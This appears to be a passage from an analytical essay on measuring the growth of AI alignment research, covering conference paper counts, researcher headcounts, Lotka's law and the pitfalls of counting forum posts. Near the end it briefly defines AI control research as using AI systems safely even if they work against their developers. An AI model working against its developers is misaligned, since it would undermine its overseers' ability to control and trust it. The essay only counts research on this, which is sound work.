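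AI research as a whole was expanding during the period. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of 13 leading AI conferences, found that the number of papers grew faster after 2015 in all five subfields it covered. Some of the rise in the 4,621 papers therefore likely reflects AI's general growth, but the size of that effect is unclear without the classifier's error rate. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of AI safety papers, also found rising yearly numbers from 2016 and assumed that this was partly due to the spread of deep learning.

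A better test is to measure alignment papers as a share of all AI papers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did this for 69,290 papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Their share rose only about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Safety research outgrew AI research as a whole, but most of the increase came after the 2022 dataset ends. In 2023 there were still only 160 safety papers, 1.5% of the total.

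Silva also used a second check that the 2022 team's method lacked. One language model screened all the papers generously, and another reread the candidates to check whether safety was a main goal. The second reading kept 68.8% of the safety papers. When a different model repeated the work, its results matched closely on which papers to keep at the first stage but less well on how central safety was to each paper. The exact counts therefore still depend on how central the analyst requires safety to be.

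The two studies found very different distributions of research topics. Alignment foundations was the largest of the 2022 clusters, with 31% of the items. In Silva's data, the largest category is interpretability (the study of how models work inside). The closest category to alignment foundations is agent foundations, with 37 of 2,182 safety papers, or 1.7%. The results differ partly because language models changed the field after 2022. But Silva counted only conference papers, and the theorists in the 2022 data published mainly on the Alignment Forum, so a conference count would have missed most of them in any year.

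### Later versions of the dataset

Version 1.0 of the dataset lets users distinguish hand-picked papers from machine-picked ones. According to its documentation, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), each arXiv entry includes whether a person labelled it as alignment research, how many citation steps separate it from the hand-picked papers, and the classifier's score. Users who distrust the 75% cut-off can therefore set a higher one or remove all the automatic additions.

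In September 2022 a group of software engineers called Alignment Ecosystem Development took up the project. They had worked together on Stampy, a volunteer site that answers questions about AI safety. One member wrote in *AI Alignment Literature* (2022) that the aim was to make the dataset searchable for researchers. *Introducing AlignmentSearch* describes a chatbot that three McGill University students built separately, which answered questions by retrieving passages from the dataset. The students removed LessWrong posts with negative karma so that the chatbot wouldn't repeat bad arguments. At that point the data still ended in June 2022. The chatbot later moved to Stampy's website.

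Stampy's volunteers now maintain the dataset. The version they published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, has 14,271 entries (*AI Alignment Research Dataset*), about a third of the number in the 2022 table. The difference doesn't show how the amount of alignment writing changed, because the 2022 team included LessWrong posts on every subject, while the newer version has only a selection. The newer version also has selected posts from the EA Forum and some research blogs that the original lacked. In the file list of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, the Alignment Forum file is 80 megabytes and the LessWrong file is 56. In 2026, a maintainer wrote that the published copy was out of date and that the code for collecting the texts needed work.

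That remark came in a discussion of a newer collection, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which has nearly 4,000 papers. Its author, a former quantitative trader, started with about 350 papers found by Anthropic's model Claude, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read and summarise the roughly 3,000 it confidently classified as being about AI safety. Citing several safety papers made a paper a candidate for this collection, whereas the 2022 classifier had used papers cited by safety papers as negative examples. The author expects that papers from 2020 and 2021 are missing, which would make growth since then look too fast. The collection also has few forum posts, because they rarely appear in citation records.

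For its 2025 annual review of technical AI safety, the research group Arb Research processed all Alignment Forum posts and every alignment paper on arXiv. It then arranged about 800 links by research agenda, spending around two hours on each entry. It chose the categories based on what people were working on rather than with a clustering program. The review is selective and leaves out policy and misuse, so its link count can't be used to extend the 2022 growth curve.

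## How well post counts track the size of the field

People usually count alignment posts to estimate how many researchers the field has or how much research they do. The count is a useful proxy only if posts rise and fall with these quantities. Stephen McAleese, who has twice estimated how many people work on AI safety, stated this assumption in 2022. McAleese expected that if the number of researchers grew fivefold by the end of the decade, the yearly number of posts or papers would too.

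### Posts, people and papers since 2022

McAleese lists organisations that work on AI safety and adds up the estimated number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of part-time work. The 2022 estimate was about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) raised these figures to about 600 and 500. A curve fitted to the technical totals from 2010 to 2025 grows by 21% a year.

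*How much of ML research is about AI safety* provides an independent measure of research output. It used a language model to identify AI safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong posts on all subjects | 5,330 | 4,826 | −9% |
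| Technical FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list | 386 | 580 to 605 | +50% to +57% |
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 48 | 370 | +671% |
| All papers at the three conferences | 4,998 | 8,905 | +78% |

The FTE figures are totals for the listed organisations. The 2024 figure is a range because three of them closed that year and may or may not be included. Posts fell while the numbers of people and papers rose, so anyone using LessWrong's post total to measure the field's size would have concluded that it shrank.

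The post totals cover every subject, though, so AI posts may still have increased. Suppose 2,000 of the posts in 2022 were about AI. For AI posts to grow by half, to 3,000, posts on everything else would have had to fall 45%, from 3,330 to 1,826. A drop that large is possible, but it would have been a drastic change for the site.

### Problems with the headcounts

The headcounts are also shaky. A rise from 300 to 600 technical FTEs in three years is growth of 26% a year, but part of it comes from counting more of the organisations that already existed. McAleese listed 20 technical organisations in 2022, while the 2025 list has 39 that began in 2022 or earlier. On the 2025 list alone, technical FTEs rose from 386 to 604, or 16% a year.

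That lower rate is also flawed, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the year it began. Google DeepMind, which started in 2010, is listed with 30 technical safety FTEs for every year since, more than half of the 56 FTEs in 2015. One reader who was in the field at the time would have guessed at most 30 people in total, and McAleese agreed that the 2015 figure was too high. Backdating staff makes growth look slower than it was. But a list drawn up in 2025 could easily miss groups that dissolved years earlier, which would make growth look faster.

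Another reader noticed that the new figures for past years were all higher than the old ones. McAleese's estimate for 2016, for example, had risen from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and that the current count might therefore be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese attributed the revisions to the longer list and the backdating. Only the longer list supports the reader's suspicion, because backdating changes the figures for past years but not the latest one.

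The figures for the large AI companies are mostly guesses. McAleese estimated from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work that Google DeepMind had 30 full-time-equivalent technical staff, OpenAI 15 and Anthropic 40. One reader found the numbers for DeepMind and Anthropic surprisingly small, and another believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that the figures covered teams working on safety full time and could miss many employees who worked on it only occasionally.

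A later Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gave a much higher rough estimate of safety staff at the leading companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, the estimate was about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese's figure for these companies is 105, including non-technical staff. Using Olson's figure instead would raise the 2025 total from 1,100 to nearly 1,370. But Mentat points out that the column's definition of safety work is unclear, and Olson may have included people who work on everyday product safety.

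Headcounts of university researchers can be too low or too high. McAleese listed 10 technical safety FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the figure at 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed there did relevant work. The Berkeley researcher also objected that McAleese was counting people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label. McAleese accepted this, and had already suspected, in a reply to *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that academic safety work was growing faster than the new organisations.

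### Forum authors in the headcount

The 2022 estimate depends partly on forum activity. About 80 of the 300 technical researchers came from a row called "Other", which McAleese compiled by searching everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum over about six months for people who didn't work at a listed organisation. A busier forum would therefore have produced a larger headcount. The 2025 list has no such row, so it depends less on the forum, but it leaves out most independent researchers.

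McAleese made the "Other" row after readers complained that an earlier draft counted people twice, once at their organisation and once as forum authors. One reader said every researcher they had checked had a LessWrong account and most also had an Alignment Forum account. McAleese found that only 15% of people who wrote about AI safety on LessWrong also had an Alignment Forum account.

Both can be true. Most researchers may use the forums even though most people who write about AI safety on LessWrong are not researchers. Take an invented site where 200 researchers and 1,000 other people write about AI. If another 500 interested readers start posting, the number of authors rises by 42% and the number of researchers stays the same. (The 15% is only a rough guide to who is a researcher, because the Alignment Forum admits members mainly by invitation.)

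### Lotka's law

McAleese had an argument for expecting posts to grow in step with researchers. It rests on Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly the members of a field publish:

authors with X posts = C / Xⁿ

C is the number of authors with exactly one post, and n sets how quickly the number of authors falls as the number of posts per author, X, rises. In many fields n is about 2. McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted the Alignment Forum best over six months, and set C at 80.

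| Posts per author (X) | Calculation | Authors | Posts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 / 1^2.3 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 / 2^2.3 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 80 / 3^2.3 | 6 | 18 |

McAleese set C to 80, the number of people who had posted at all in those six months, but C should be the number who had posted exactly once. With C = 80, the law implies about 115 authors in total. A total of 80 would require a C of about 56.

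McAleese then doubled C and found that the number of posts doubled too. This has to happen, whatever the data look like. Multiplying each group of authors by its number of posts and adding up gives

total posts = C × (1 + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1/3ⁿ⁻¹ + …)

The part in brackets depends only on n, so if n stays the same, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of posts. Keeping n fixed means assuming that a larger field has the same mix of occasional and prolific authors as a smaller one. McAleese assumed this, reasoning that new researchers would add to both groups equally.

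Newcomers may well write less than established authors, at least at first. The three rows above contain 102 authors and 130 posts. If another 102 people join and each writes one post, the number of authors doubles but the number of posts rises by only 78%, to 232. McAleese fitted n to a single period, so to test the assumption, someone would have to fit it separately for several years and see whether it changes.

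### Papers by people outside the safety organisations

Most of the growth in safety papers at conferences came from papers with no link to a known safety organisation or funder. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found such links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Papers without a link therefore increased from 4 to 804. The study estimates that its search missed about 10% of links to organisations, which is far too few to change this result.

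Most of the recent growth in safety papers has therefore come from people who probably aren't in McAleese's headcount, and many of them may never have posted on LessWrong. The three measures disagree partly because they cover different groups of people.

The definition of safety research matters at least as much. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in research, uses a very broad one. Its *How we define AI safety tools* includes any research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few side effects. Using that definition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315%, or roughly fourfold. Kirchner and colleagues found a twentyfold increase over the same years. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found nearly the same growth as the earlier ETO report for 2018 to 2023, when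 safety made up about 2% of all AI research.

ETO's *AI safety* also shows growth in places that the forums and headcounts barely cover. From 2019 to 2024, safety articles with authors in China increased by 365%, compared with 66% for the United States. McAleese's technical list has one research group in China, with 10 FTEs.

Paper counts have their own problems. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives the opinion that most of the papers in its collection were not substantive, and that academics had written them mainly to build a reputation. A topic can also outgrow the field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, began as safety research and became standard practice across the industry. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 papers on it on arXiv in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Counting all of them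 as safety research would overstate the field's growth, because much of the increase came from ordinary product development.

### Why post counts can move on their own

| Cause | Likely effect on post counts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| News | A sudden rise, then a fall | See whether new authors post again |
| Site rules | A lasting step up or down | Compare submissions with published posts |
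| AI-written text | More submissions and perhaps more posts | Count authors as well as posts |
| Writing programmes such as Inkhaven | A rise for a month or so | Remove the participants' posts |
| Writing up older, private work | Growth in a forum's early years | Look for posts that explain existing ideas |
| Publishing elsewhere | A fall, or slower growth | Follow the same researchers across sites |

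News can raise post counts within days. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, announced the resignation in a post on X that drew 159 million views. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) described the danger that AI poses to humanity's survival as suddenly "all anyone is talking about". A jump in LessWrong posts that month would be strong evidence of public attention but very weak evidence of growth in the number of researchers, because people don't become researchers in a few weeks.

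Writing up older work affected post counts most in the Alignment Forum's first years. According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, in 2017 people learned about alignment mainly by talking to a few core researchers, and learning it from public texts took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all. By 2020, 20 to 30 hours of reading could be enough. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that LessWrong had encouraged him to publish previously private dialogues. Each of these texts added to the post count when it appeared, even if the thinking behind it was years old.

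More recently, the field has moved towards work that suits other outlets. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which tracks dated events in the field's history, found that theory and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%. Experiments on models fit well into conference papers, and AI companies publish many of theirs on their own websites. Some of this work is missing from paper databases as well. In the discussion of the Claude-read collection, a former member of Anthropic's interpretability team pointed out that the monthly updates and web pages on the team's site, Transformer Circuits, contain many results that the arXiv versions lack.

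*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to measure the companies' safety efforts from the research on their websites. Its author said the measurement was accurate but its connection to the quantity of interest was dubious. The same warning applies to using post counts to measure the size of the field.

### The case for counting posts

Anyone can count last month's posts today and check someone else's figures. Other measures are much slower. McAleese's two headcounts came three years apart, and ETO's 2026 update, which *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* calls its most current view yet, ends with 2024. Posts are probably the best of these measures for noticing a sudden change in what people are discussing.

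Forums also contain research that paper counts miss, since much of the best alignment work on LessWrong appears nowhere else. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* does not cover workshop papers, preprints, reports or blog posts, though it acknowledges that they make up a large part of safety research. It found only nine papers in eight years on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. McAleese lists 10 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI control at Redwood Research alone.
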